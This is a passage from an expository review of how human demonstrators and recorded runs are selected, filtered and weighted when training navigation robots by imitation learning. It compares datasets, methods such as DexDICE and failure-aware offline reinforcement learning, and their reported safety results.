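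The two systems also differed in their inputs and in how they learned, so this result doesn't prove that the workers' driving caused the collisions. Another system in the same comparison, which steered by estimated distances to obstacles and used none of the workers' commands, collided in 33 of 40 trials. Testing whether the workers' driving was the cause would require a second behavior-cloning policy with the same network, trained only on recordings from the better drivers.

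When Müller and colleagues trained the floor detector on the workers' images from one home, the robot collided in 10 of 20 trials. With images from six homes it collided in 6, and with images from all 72 it collided in 3. The number of images grew with the number of homes, so the trials don't show how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from quantity. But they suggest that recordings from drivers of unknown skill can train a robot to detect the floor, even if it shouldn't copy their steering.

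### A driver who had to be consistent

A much older project tried to make its driver behave consistently from the start. LeCun, Muller and colleagues, in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, trained a half-meter-long remote-controlled truck to avoid obstacles using only camera images. They collected data on 17 days in the winter of 2003–04, in parks, backyards and cluttered construction areas.

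The driver had to go straight until an obstacle came within a threatening distance and then steer around it, always starting the turn at about the same distance. The researchers considered this consistency necessary. If a driver sometimes turns three meters before a bush and sometimes one meter before it, training averages the commands into a weak turn.

The rules specified when to turn, but apparently not which way. When LeCun and colleagues sorted the commands into left, straight and right, the trained network disagreed with the driver on 35.8% of test frames, which they attribute partly to the fact that left and right can both be valid. They add that a disagreement does not necessarily mean a crash, since the network may just have turned a moment earlier or later.

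The driver wore video goggles that showed the picture from one of the truck's two cameras. A driver who walks behind the robot can react to things the network cannot see, and the goggles largely prevent this. They may also make the driving worse, because the driver loses depth perception and peripheral vision.

The researchers removed the segments in which the driver was moving the truck into position, and did no other manual cleaning. Radio interference had damaged about 5% of the frames, which they kept so that the network would train under realistic conditions. The paper doesn't state how many people drove or how the researchers chose them.

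Despite the careful instructions, the truck crashed about every 20 m on average in complex environments, according to *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021). At its usual speed of 2 m/s, that is one crash every ten seconds. The cameras, the radio link and the small network of the time probably contributed, so the crash rate is weak evidence about the driver.

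### People who walk instead of drive

Nguyen and colleagues collected their dataset, MuSoHu, without a robot. People wore a helmet with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones and walked to set destinations in and around Washington, DC. The researchers recorded about 300 walks, totaling 20 hours and 100 km. They report 13 demonstrators in the abstract but seven in the description of the procedure.

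They treat these people as experts because most humans are good at moving through public spaces. They asked the demonstrators to walk in a socially compliant way and describe no screening. The assumption of expertise is reasonable for walking, but it doesn't fully extend to wheeled robots. A pedestrian can step off a curb or turn sideways in a narrow gap, where a wheeled robot copying the same path may have to squeeze through at full width.

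On many routes, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a casual walk, a neutral one and a rushed one, because people in a hurry may walk faster and leave others less room. They labeled each walk, so an engineer can leave out the rushed ones or train a policy that distinguishes the three. A policy trained on all three without the labels will sometimes hurry for no reason. They also observe that hurried people may apologize for being less polite. A robot trained on the recordings can learn to pass close to people without learning the apology that makes this acceptable.

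The recordings contain no joystick commands, so the researchers calculate speed and turn rate from the change in the walker's estimated position between frames. As a first test, they trained a behavior-cloning policy on ten walks and ran it on a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot. Both avoided obstacles, but the paper reports no collision rate.

*MUSON* (2025) is a dataset of images from the MuSoHu recordings, labelled with the right action and an explanation of the choice. Experts checked that the action, the reasoning and the explanation were consistent, a check that MuSoHu lacks. These experts reviewed labels and may never have worn the recording helmet. The dataset treats each image as a separate decision and leaves out the walker's long-term destination. This focuses the labels on immediate safety, but it is hard to tell from a single image how fast a person is approaching.

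### Newer datasets with programs and raters

Other recent datasets collect people's opinions along with the motion. For *Bi3* (2026), 74 participants in the United States and France walked near one of two types of robot in a confined laboratory space and gave their impressions of the robot's performance. Five navigation programs controlled the robots, with no human driver, so a policy trained to copy the robots would have those programs as its demonstrators. The participants' impressions could help decide which program is worth copying.

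According to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), SocNav2 uses people's ratings of how acceptable a robot's behavior is as the training signal. The survey contrasts this with DynaBARN, whose teleoperated runs among moving obstacles contain little explicit social reasoning. *ACME* (2026) covers several cultures and several kinds of robot in one dataset, which matters given the warning about regional habits in SCAND.

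The older datasets are still useful alongside these, because training a policy by behavior cloning requires motion commands from a demonstrator, and opinions about a robot's motion can't replace them.

### What happens when researchers delete the waiting

In their hallway study, Selvaraj and colleagues drove the robot themselves and recruited no outside participants. They deleted long periods when the robot stood still, but did not look for outliers because they wanted the network to learn the real distribution of the data.

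Müller and colleagues also removed stationary frames. This makes sense because, if a large share of the data shows a robot standing still, a network can achieve a low loss by predicting zero speed, and the robot may never start moving. But standing still is sometimes the safest action. Suppose a driver waits six seconds for a person to leave a doorway and then takes four seconds to drive through. At ten frames per second, the recording has 60 frames of waiting and 40 of driving. If the engineers delete the 60 waiting frames, the recording shows the robot approaching an occupied doorway and then driving on without waiting.

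Nobody walked through the hallway during the recordings, so this deletion probably doesn't explain why the robot later hit a person. The same step would do more damage to recordings from a busy corridor.

Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead kept the demonstrator's stops. They wanted a simulated robot to let a person through a narrow doorway first, so they marked every point where the demonstrator had stopped for at least three seconds, unless the robot was only turning on the spot, and added these stops to the training data. They had only 15 demonstrations, which they extended with artificial variations. In 13 new situations with five runs each, the robot succeeded about 92% of the time, compared with about 82% for a planner with a hand-written rule for backing off. Other parts of their method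 contributed to the result, so it does not show how much keeping the stops helped.

### Five kinds of selection criteria

The criteria in these projects fall into five kinds.

| Criterion | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Karnan and colleagues and Selvaraj and colleagues drove themselves; Han and colleagues relied on an "expert human operator" | Bad habits, tiredness, lack of practice with the controls |
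| Instructions | LeCun and colleagues demanded consistent turns; Müller and colleagues asked for short, smooth runs | Drivers who ignore the instructions, and instructions that reward unsafe driving |
| Outcome of the run | CeDR-Nav counts only successful episodes | Near misses, and people who had to get out of the way |
| Measured properties | Müller and colleagues required a minimum length; other projects favor smooth motion | Any danger that the chosen measure does not capture |
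| Ratings by others | SocNav2 uses acceptability scores; *Bi3* records participants' impressions | Dangers the raters did not notice, and rare events |

Credentials are the most common criterion for choosing demonstrators and the hardest to evaluate. Researchers who drive their own robot know where its sensors work poorly and can avoid those situations. This keeps the recordings clean but leaves the robot with no examples of those situations to learn from. Researchers who know the robot well may also still drive it inconsiderately around pedestrians.

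Outcome filters can accept runs in which the robot crowds a pedestrian, even though they look more objective. For example, a robot 60 cm wide is driving at 1 m/s down a corridor 1.8 m wide when a pedestrian comes toward it. In one run, the operator keeps the robot in the middle, which leaves 60 cm on either side. The pedestrian has to flatten herself against the wall, and the robot passes her with 20 cm to spare and reaches its goal after 20 seconds. In a second run, the operator pulls over, waits four seconds for the pedestrian to pass, and reaches the goal after 24 seconds.

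Both runs end at the goal without a collision, so a filter that checks only the outcome keeps both. If it also ranks runs by speed, the first one places higher. Behavior cloning then trains the robot on 200 moments, recorded at ten per second, in which the robot holds its course while a pedestrian gets out of its way. She prevented the collision, but the robot's recorded commands don't show that. Han and colleagues encountered pedestrians who were looking at their phones, and if the trained robot meets one in the corridor, neither may give way.

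Measuring clearance would catch this run, because 20 cm is well below the usual threshold of half a meter. But suppose the pedestrian sees the robot early and retreats into a side room while it is still three meters away. The distance between them never falls below 80 cm, so the run also passes the clearance test, even though the robot forced her off her path.

Detecting that requires looking at how the person moved. Kathuria and colleagues describe earlier work that does something similar, giving more weight to demonstrations in which the people nearby moved with less jerk, meaning fewer abrupt changes in acceleration. This measure would flag a pedestrian who leaps aside, but would probably miss one who sees the robot coming, stops calmly and waits for it to pass.

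Asking the pedestrian would often settle the matter, but researchers mostly collect ratings of the finished policy. The 14 participants in the SCAND study, for example, rated robots that were driving themselves, not the recordings used to train them. People can also only rate what they noticed, so someone whom the robot narrowly missed from behind may report feeling perfectly safe.

Combining criteria helps because a run that forces someone aside is less likely to pass all of them, but researchers still have to decide what good driving is. Kathuria and colleagues say that their method depends heavily on good demonstrations, and that what makes a demonstration good is hard to quantify and differs from task to task. They hope to use a model that processes images and language to judge this in future. Someone would then have to check the model's judgments against people's.

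### What most papers leave out

In their main descriptions of the data, the papers on SCAND, MuSoHu, OpenBot-Fleet and the off-road truck do not report the demonstrators' previous experience or how often the demonstrators themselves hit something or came close to it. They also don't compare policies trained on different demonstrators. The descriptions of SCAND and MuSoHu omit the number of runs that the researchers rejected, so a reader can't tell whether they kept every run or only the best ones.

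The missing count of demonstrators' collisions matters most, because it is the nearest practical equivalent of J(π*). Without it, an engineer who sees a trained robot scrape a bench can't tell whether the robot copied its driver poorly or accurately copied the driver's own mistake.

Counting collisions would have taken little effort. If the SCAND drivers covered their 40 km without a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.075 collisions per kilometer, or one every 13 km. For 100 km of walking without a collision, the bound would be one every 33 km. These bounds are too weak to show that anyone is safe enough to imitate in a hospital, but they would provide a baseline for comparison with the trained robot's record.

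### Companies and the law

Companies have published little about how they select the human driving they train on. One early first-hand account is *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The company's engineers recorded human drivers' steering along with video from three cameras behind the windshield. The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* describes the data as less than a hundred hours of expert driving.

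The engineers said that recordings of human driving are not enough on their own, because without examples of recovery the car slowly drifts off the road. They therefore added images from the left and right cameras, which show the road as it would look if the car had strayed from the middle of its lane. These images make up for the missing examples of recovery, but they can't correct for a driver who follows too closely or brakes too late. Comparable public statements from companies that run sidewalk delivery robots are hard to find.

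The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, could force companies to keep better records. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, to look for gaps, and to check for biases that could affect people's health and safety. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also suit the place where people will use the system, so a company that trained a robot only on keep-right driving would have to consider how it would behave in Dublin, where traffic keeps left. Article 10 does not specify how skilled demonstrators must be.

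Whether a delivery robot falls under these rules depends on its design. In the 2024 text, AI counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, such as the one on machinery, and if those laws require an independent body to assess the product. A learned policy responsible for not hitting people could qualify, while one that only suggests a route and leaves emergency stops to a separate system might not. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so most university projects are outside its scope. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

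## Experiments that separate safe, fast and failed runs

Most of the projects described so far either kept or deleted each recording. A few recent experiments instead sort the recordings by kind and use each kind for a different purpose. For example, a robot can learn to move quickly from a hurried driver's runs, while a cautious driver's runs set limits on what it may do. The robot can also learn from collisions, as long as it doesn't copy them.

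### Copying a fast driver within a cautious driver's limits

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *DexDICE* that it is hard to get one person to demonstrate driving that is both fast and safe. Their method therefore uses separate recordings of cautious runs, in which the driver follows the safety rules but may be slow, and fast runs, in which the driver reaches the goal quickly but may break the rules. A larger pool of unlabeled runs, which includes both sets, shows how the robot moves in general. Nobody has to define a safe distance or assign a penalty to each moment.

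The method works with d(s, a), the share of its time that a robot spends in state s while taking action a, with later steps counting slightly less. Call this share d_P for the fast driver, d_S for the cautious driver and d_U for the pool. DexDICE looks for the d that solves

minimize D_KL(d ‖ d_P), subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution must also be physically possible, because a robot can be in a state only if it started there or drove there from another state.

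The constraint depends only on whether the cautious driver ever did something, not on how often. Suppose this driver goes down an open corridor at 0.4 m/s in 90% of the recorded moments and at 1.2 m/s in the other 10%. A policy that matched those habits would mostly drive at 0.4 m/s. DexDICE can drive at 1.2 m/s the whole way, as the fast driver did, because the cautious driver sometimes reached that speed there. But it has to slow down beside a table if the cautious driver always did.

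Seo and colleagues tested this idea on a small grid, where a computer can find the exact solution. They varied the quality of the demonstrations and averaged the results over 50 random layouts. When the cautious demonstrator performed poorly, a method that matched the demonstrator's habits also performed poorly, while a method that only stayed within the demonstrator's limits still did well.

On a real robot nobody knows d_S exactly, so the researchers estimate it:

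1. They train a classifier to tell the cautious runs from the pool, given a state and an action. If its output is C, then C/(1 − C) estimates the ratio d_S/d_U.
2. They set a cutoff so that only a small share κ of the cautious driver's own moments scores below it. Every state-action pair at or above the cutoff counts as safe.
3. They train a second classifier in the same way to estimate d_P/d_U, which is high for moments typical of the fast driver.
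4. They calculate a weight for every moment in the pool.
5. They train the policy by behavior cloning on the whole pool, multiplying each moment's loss by its weight.

The classifier in step 1 compares cautious runs with the pool because nobody has labeled the unsafe runs. If the pool is a mixture of safe and unsafe behavior, a moment that is common in the pool but rare in the cautious runs is more likely to be unsafe. The classifier can therefore rank moments correctly by how likely they are to be unsafe, even if the proportions of safe and unsafe behavior are unknown.

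The weight in step 4 is w = exp(A − 1), with

A = log(d_P/d_U) + λ·1_safe + γν(s′) − ν(s)

Here 1_safe equals 1 inside the estimated safe region and 0 outside it, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Training adjusts λ, which sets how strongly the safe region counts, and the function ν, which accounts for where each action leads. On the real robot, λ started at 5, so a moment inside the region initially counted e⁵ (about 148) times as much as an otherwise identical moment outside it.

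### What the safety theorem assumes

Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that stays inside the estimated region never does anything unsafe, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Unsafe" here covers everything in the pool that the cautious driver would never do. A perfect classifier scores all of it at exactly zero. If the learned classifier is never wrong by more than ε, it scores these moments at ε or less, so a cutoff above ε rejects every one of them. The cutoff is high enough if nearly all cautious moments have a true score above 2ε and

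κ > κ₀ + √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of recorded cautious moments and κ₀ is the share of them that even a perfect classifier would score low.

For 95% confidence and κ = 1%, the value used in the simulations, this takes more than 18,000 independent moments even if κ₀ is zero. For κ = 20%, the value used on the real robot, it takes 47. Moments from the same run are not independent, so ten recorded runs may well be too few for κ = 1%.

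The most important assumption is that everything the cautious driver did was safe. Without it, as the researchers acknowledge, the theorem only shows that the policy agrees with the cautious driver. If an engineer labels the run that forced a pedestrian against the corridor wall "cautious", crowding pedestrians becomes part of the safe region, and the proof doesn't guarantee their safety.

The researchers' own simulations don't strictly meet this assumption. They counted a run as safe if its total cost stayed below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so a "safe" run could contain many unsafe moments. The classifier also fell short of the theorem's guarantee. For κ = 1%, a cutoff should accept 99% of safe moments and no unsafe ones, so the probability that the classifier ranks a random safe moment above a random unsafe one should be at least 0.99. Across 11 simulated tasks, it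 was between 0.64 and 0.95.

The proof also doesn't fully apply to the robot, because the trained policy draws its commands from a bell curve. A bell curve gives every possible command some probability, so the policy can't stay strictly inside any region. In six simulated tasks, it acted outside the estimated region in 14.9% of steps on average, and in 38% on the worst task. Seo and colleagues then added a filter that nudges each command back toward the region before the robot executes it. The filter cut the average to 0.9% of steps and reduced task performance by about 4%.

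### A robot test with one operator

For the real test, Seo and colleagues used a four-wheeled robot about 75 cm long, which had to cross an arena with two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick. Ten were cautious, ten were aggressive, and the researchers left the other 94 unlabeled. They counted the robot as too close when its laser scanner measured less than 0.65 m to the nearest obstacle, and as colliding below 0.15 m. Each method had ten trials:

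| Method | Reached the goal | Average time to goal | Time spent too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning on the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Behavior cloning on moments in the estimated safe region | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE, which matches both drivers' habits | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| FISOR-IL, which learns from estimated safety costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
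| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

The first row matters most for choosing demonstrators. A policy trained only on cautious driving still spent 3.81% of its time too close to obstacles, or about 1.4 seconds of a 36-second run. Behavior cloning on the estimated safe region spent a higher percentage of its time too close, but only about 1.0 second, because it reached the goal in less than half the time.

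The cautious policy learned from only ten runs, while DexDICE could draw on all 114, so the cautious policy probably had few examples of how to move away from an obstacle after drifting toward it. The cautious runs may also have included moments when the robot was less than 0.65 m from an obstacle. In both of the cautious policy's failed trials, the robot stalled before the goal without hitting anything. If it stalled beside an obstacle, the waiting counted as time too close.

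DexDICE succeeded in all ten of its trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% by the bound for clean records. Its ten paths were also almost identical, so the trials were hardly independent. The comparison with the cautious policy is just as uncertain. If the two were equally reliable, there would still be about a 24% chance that both failures in their 20 trials came from the cautious policy. DemoDICE's two failures were timeouts, so three of the five methods had no collisions. DexDICE's advantage over the other two is that it finished every run and kept its distance.

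DexDICE reached the goal in less than half the time of the cautious policy, although it was supposed to do only what the cautious driver had done. The cautious driver may sometimes have driven fast in open space, or the classifier may have accepted fast driving that the cautious driver never showed. The second explanation would be more worrying, because the robot would have gone beyond what the driver demonstrated without any sign of it in the results.

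The operator also had to act out both styles, and a researcher driving aggressively in an arena may drive differently from a delivery worker who is late. The arena contained no pedestrians, so the test did not measure how well the method keeps its distance from people.

### Where the method fails in simulation

Seo and colleagues used simulation to vary the demonstrators' quality directly. They trained four artificial drivers, each either safe or unsafe and either good or mediocre at the task. For six tasks, they then mixed the drivers' runs in different proportions, with 20 cautious and 20 fast runs each time.

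DexDICE still performed well and stayed within the cost limit when only 5% of the cautious runs came from the better driver and the rest were mediocre. Most of the other methods got much worse. This would mean that a company's cautious demonstrators don't have to be skilled as long as they are safe.

The fast drivers must be chosen with more care. DexDICE began to exceed the cost limit when only one fast run in 20 was also safe, because the fast and safe sets overlapped too little. It also struggled with just two cautious runs, because the classifier could not estimate the safe region from so few. When the researchers counted a run as fast only if it beat every safe run, the cost rose to 1.6 and 1.8 times the limit on two of the six tasks. On a separate circle-driving task, the cost was twice the limit even after the researchers picked the best κ for that task.

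They also replaced some of the cautious runs with unsafe ones to simulate labeling mistakes. Performance held up when a moderate share was replaced, which suggests that occasional mistakes do little harm. But they tested only one task, with 200 cautious runs, 20 times as many as on the real robot. They also replaced only some of the runs, so the test does not cover a bad habit that all the cautious drivers share.

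### Collisions that the policy never copies

DexDICE learns speed from risky runs but does not use collisions in any special way. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, use recordings that end in a collision only to teach the robot which situations are dangerous. They argue that these runs don't show the robot what to do, as successful runs do, so a policy should never copy actions from them.

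Their method builds on implicit Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning. The robot earns a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and a small reward for each bit of progress. One network learns V(s), the total reward to expect from state s. Another learns Q(s, a), the total to expect after taking action a there, by minimizing

(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

where r is the immediate reward. Both networks train on successes and collisions. The policy trains on successes alone, with the loss

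−exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)

This is behavior cloning that gives more weight to better-than-expected actions. Suppose the robot clears a table leg by 5 cm in one successful run, but almost the same command ends in a crash in several others. The crashes lower Q for that command. If Q − V falls from 0 to −2, then with β = 1 the weight of the near miss falls from 1 to 0.14. The near miss stays in the training data but has little effect on the policy.

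The collisions can only change how much weight the successful actions get. If no successful run shows how to back out of a dead end, the policy won't learn to do it from any number of crashes there.

Wang and colleagues trained on 200,000 simulated moments, of which a tenth came from runs that ended in a collision. They tested each method on 50 tasks in each of three simulated rooms and repeated the tests. These are the overall results, with the reported spread after each collision rate:

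| Training | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning on successes | 13.11% ± 3.66 | 82.22% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, collisions simply mixed in | 14.80% ± 3.01 | 80.80% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, successes only | 12.33% ± 2.71 | 83.27% |
| Failure-aware method | 10.89% ± 1.57 | 85.33% |

The failure-aware method's collision rate is 2.2 percentage points lower than behavior cloning's and 1.4 points lower than that of training on successes. Each gap is smaller than the spread in the other method's results. With three repetitions of 150 tasks, the rates correspond to 49 collisions in 450 runs for the failure-aware method and 59 for behavior cloning. If these two methods were equally safe and the runs were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

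Only the 3.9-point gap between the failure-aware method and the mixed data exceeds both spreads. The failure-aware method also had the lowest collision rate in all three rooms, and the mixed data had the highest. The results therefore suggest that careless mixing is harmful, but they give much weaker support to the claim that adding failed runs makes a robot safer than using successful runs alone.

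The failure-aware method's improvement over training on mixed data could come partly from using fewer collisions, and not only from keeping them out of the policy's training. Collision runs supplied about 10% of the training examples in the mixed data, but only 1.5% of the examples for the value networks in the failure-aware method, or about four in each batch of 256. Wang and colleagues chose this low share to keep the robot from becoming too cautious.

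The "expert" in this study was a program that had learned to navigate by reinforcement learning, and it produced both the successful runs and the collisions without a human driver. A learned policy may crash in situations that a person handles easily, and a person may crash because they glanced at a phone, which the laser scan doesn't record.

The researchers also ran the policies on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one. The failure-aware policy completed the courses and avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, while the others collided or got stuck. The researchers don't report how many trials they ran, so the results show that the policy can run on real robots but not how often it fails.

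### Bad driving on purpose

People did provide the bad examples for Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications*. Operators steered a simulated robot with a keyboard and recorded both desirable and undesirable driving. The researchers gave the desirable examples a label γ of +1 and the undesirable ones −1, and used them to learn a reward function. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

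The method compares examples x and x′, each a combination of what the robot observes and what it does, using

k = cos(π(γ − γ′)/2) · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

The second factor is close to 1 for similar examples and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by l. The cosine is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. A good example therefore raises the reward for similar behavior, and a bad one lowers it. Where good and bad examples overlap, their effects partly cancel out.

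To choose a command, the robot simulates the next three seconds for 120 combinations of speed and turn rate. It scores each combination by the learned reward plus two hand-written rules, one for progress toward the goal and one for distance from obstacles. The weight of the learned reward shrinks to zero as the robot approaches the goal, but the weight of the obstacle rule stays constant, so that rule still applies in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Because the look-ahead relies on a simulation, Kim and colleagues then used DAgger to train a faster policy that copies its choices.

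They tested the look-ahead controller in a simulated elevator, where two people boarded with the robot while a third got out. With 500 trials for each of two arrangements, the success rates were:

| Reward used | People on the right | People on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Without the learned reward | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| Without the obstacle rule | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Without the goal rule | 99.4% | 99.4% |

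The demonstrations clearly helped, more than the obstacle rule did, but removing the learned reward removes the good and bad examples together. Kim and colleagues tested the bad examples separately only in a simple scene with one stationary person, and reported the result as maps. Adding 337 bad samples to 446 good ones lowered the reward near the person, as intended. Kim and colleagues give no success or collision rate for a robot trained without the bad examples, so it is unknown how much of the 99% depends on them.

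The simulated people also moved away from the robot to some extent, because the pedestrian model includes a force that pushes people and the robot apart. Some of the successes may depend on people giving way. The researchers also ran the system with participants at a real elevator, but they give no success rate for those trials.

The labels could take any value between −1 and +1, so a clumsy but harmless run might get 0.3, but the researchers used only the two extremes. Choosing between 0.3 and 0.4 for thousands of moments would require either very patient raters or an automatic quality score.

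### When the safe expert is not very safe

Before DexDICE, Kwon, Lee and colleagues paired a fast expert with a safe one in *Safe CoR*, which uses reinforcement learning with explicit safety penalties. Their constraint reward is a number between 0 and 1 that exceeds 0.5 when the robot's state is closer to the fast expert's states than to the safe expert's.

Training uses this number twice. It is added to the reward, which encourages the robot to follow the fast expert, and to the safety cost, so that following the fast expert uses up some of the permitted risk. The robot can therefore imitate the fast expert when it is well within its risk limit, but does better to follow the safe expert when it is close to that limit.

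In a driving simulator, both experts were policies that Kwon and colleagues had trained with different cost limits. The comparison also included a human driver:

| Driver | Violations per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 25.59 | 97% |
| Safe expert | 9.14 | 62% |
| Human | 0 | 100% |
| OffTRC, a safe reinforcement learning method | 23.32 | 94% |
| OffTRC with both experts | 8.88 | 93% |

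The violations are crashes and departures from the road. Adding the two experts cut them by 62% and barely changed the success rate. But the learner still had nearly as many violations as its safe expert, which was much worse than the human. That expert was called safe only because it had trained under a stricter limit than the other one. A method that uses such an expert to define a safe region, as DexDICE does, would include the expert's crashes in that region.

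The benefit also varied with the learning method. With CPO, the two experts reduced violations from 16.03 to 13.71. With SDAC, they made almost no difference to violations, and the success rate fell from 17% to 2%.

Kwon and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real wheeled robot. They report an 88% reduction in violations, but this figure comes from SDAC alone, where the average fell from 349 to 41 per run of up to 1,000 steps. With SDAC, the robot still incurred more than twice the permitted cost. With CPO, violations fell from 19 to none, and OffTRC had none with or without the experts. Because the robot learns through practice and penalties, the method is better suited to a simulator than to a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

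### Whether to discard unsafe runs

In the closest thing to a direct test, Seo and colleagues used 38 simulated tasks to compare DexDICE with methods that discard more of the data. Each task had ten cautious runs, ten fast ones and a large unlabeled pool. Trained programs produced the recordings.

| What the policy learns to copy | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks with the best performance among methods within the limit |
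|---|---|---|
| The fast runs | 5 of 38 | 1 |
| Only moments inside the estimated safe region | 19 of 38 | 5 |
| Only moments that look both safe and fast | 3 of 38 | 3 |
| The cautious runs, weighted by DWBC | 7 of 38 | 3 |
| The cautious runs, weighted by DemoDICE | 32 of 38 | 9 |
| The whole pool, weighted by DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 19 |

Deleting moments that look unsafe and copying the rest worked much worse than DexDICE, although both used the same kind of estimate of the safe region. This is probably because the filter scores each moment separately. It keeps the harmless first seconds of a run that later cuts a corner, and a policy that copies them reaches the same corner with no example of what to do there. DexDICE's weights depend on where each action leads.

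But leaving the risky runs out of the policy's training data can also be safe. DemoDICE trained its policy only on the cautious runs and stayed within the limit on one more task than DexDICE. It used the fast runs only to decide which cautious moments to emphasize, and it kept the policy close to the cautious driver's overall behavior. DWBC also copied only cautious runs and favored the moments that looked fast, but it lacked this constraint and broke the limit on most tasks. In these simulations, keeping the risky runs mainly made the robot better at its task, and did not make it safer than the best method that left them out.

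There are still reasons to keep the fast runs. A robot that takes 36 seconds over a 17-second trip may block a corridor, and its owner may be tempted to raise its speed limit by hand. A fast run can also contain many safe moments, so deleting the whole run because of one bad corner wastes most of it.

The argument for keeping collisions is that successful runs alone can't show how close to a wall is too close. The evidence that keeping them helps is thin, since the improvement Wang and colleagues found over training on successes is within the spread of their results. Citing *No Experts, No Problem* (2025), a paper by Hoang, Mai and Varakantham on learning what to avoid from bad demonstrations, they also warn that naively mixing successes and failures often degrades a policy. An engineer who keeps failed runs therefore has to label them and store them separately, because if a run loses its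 label and ends up in an ordinary behavior-cloning dataset, the robot will learn to copy the crash.

Collisions by human operators are also scarce. Wang and colleagues' dataset contains about 20,000 moments from runs that ended in a collision, and each run was limited to 200 steps, so the program must have crashed at least 100 times. If human operators hit something once every 13 km, recording 100 collisions would take 1,300 km of driving, more than 30 times the distance in SCAND. Most of those collisions would probably be with walls and furniture, and nobody should try to record many with people. Engineers who want examples of collisions with people will have to stage them in simulation, as Kim and colleagues did, and staged bad driving may not resemble real bad driving.

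## Experiments on operator skill and on filtering recorded demonstrations

An operator who drives badly on purpose may not drive like an unskilled one. Researchers have compared real beginners with experts mostly on robot arms that pick up, place or assemble objects. They usually measure how often the arm completes its task, so dropping a can and hitting a bystander would each count as one failure. Most methods for scoring and filtering recordings also come from research on robot arms, and hardly any of the tests involved a robot moving among people.

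### Six operators with different levels of skill

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded six people operating simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Later papers use these recordings, known as RoboMimic, as a standard test. In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. In the Square task, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision.

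The researchers trained one policy by plain behavior cloning, which uses only the current observation, and another with a recurrent network, which also uses the moments before it. These are the success rates:

| Recordings used for training | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Square, plain | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
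| 100 from adequate operators | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 200 from inexperienced and experienced operators | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

With plain behavior cloning, the success rates of policies trained on the experienced and inexperienced pairs' recordings differed by 27 points on Can and 37 on Square. Adding the inexperienced pair's 100 recordings to the experienced pair's lowered the plain policy's success rate on Square by 12 points but raised the recurrent policy's by 7.

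Skill still mattered for the recurrent network. When it learned Square from 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, it succeeded 84.0% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than with the mixed set of 200. Part of that advantage may come from learning one person's style instead of four people's. Each skill group also contained only two people, so one operator's quirks could account for some of the differences between groups.

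These figures are somewhat inflated, because Mandlekar and colleagues saved many versions of each policy during training, tested them all in simulation and reported the best. That took about 2,000 test runs for each policy that received exact object positions, and an engineer can't make that many test drives among pedestrians. When the researchers instead picked the version with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, success was 10% to 100% lower in relative terms.

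Mandlekar and colleagues also compared human recordings with ones made by a program at various stages of its training. On the program's recordings of the Can task, an offline reinforcement learning method called BCQ scored 75.3% and plain behavior cloning 64.7%. On the six people's recordings of the same task, BCQ scored 62.7% and behavior cloning 86.0%. They point out that people don't act on the current observation alone, and that different people use different strategies. Programs supplied the demonstrations in most of the experiments on mixing safe, fast and failed runs, so those results may not hold for human drivers either.

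### Quality as closeness to the demonstrator

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, found existing notions of quality, such as the demonstrator's proficiency, too loose. They define the quality of a dataset as

Q = −D(ρ_π, ρ_E)

where ρ_E describes how often the demonstrator visits each state, ρ_π describes the same for the policy trained on the data, and D measures how much the two differ. A dataset is good if the trained robot stays in the places where the demonstrator went. Q therefore depends on the training method and the number of recordings as well as on the demonstrator.

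If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they prove that

D(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ (T − t) δₜ, for t = 0 to T − 1

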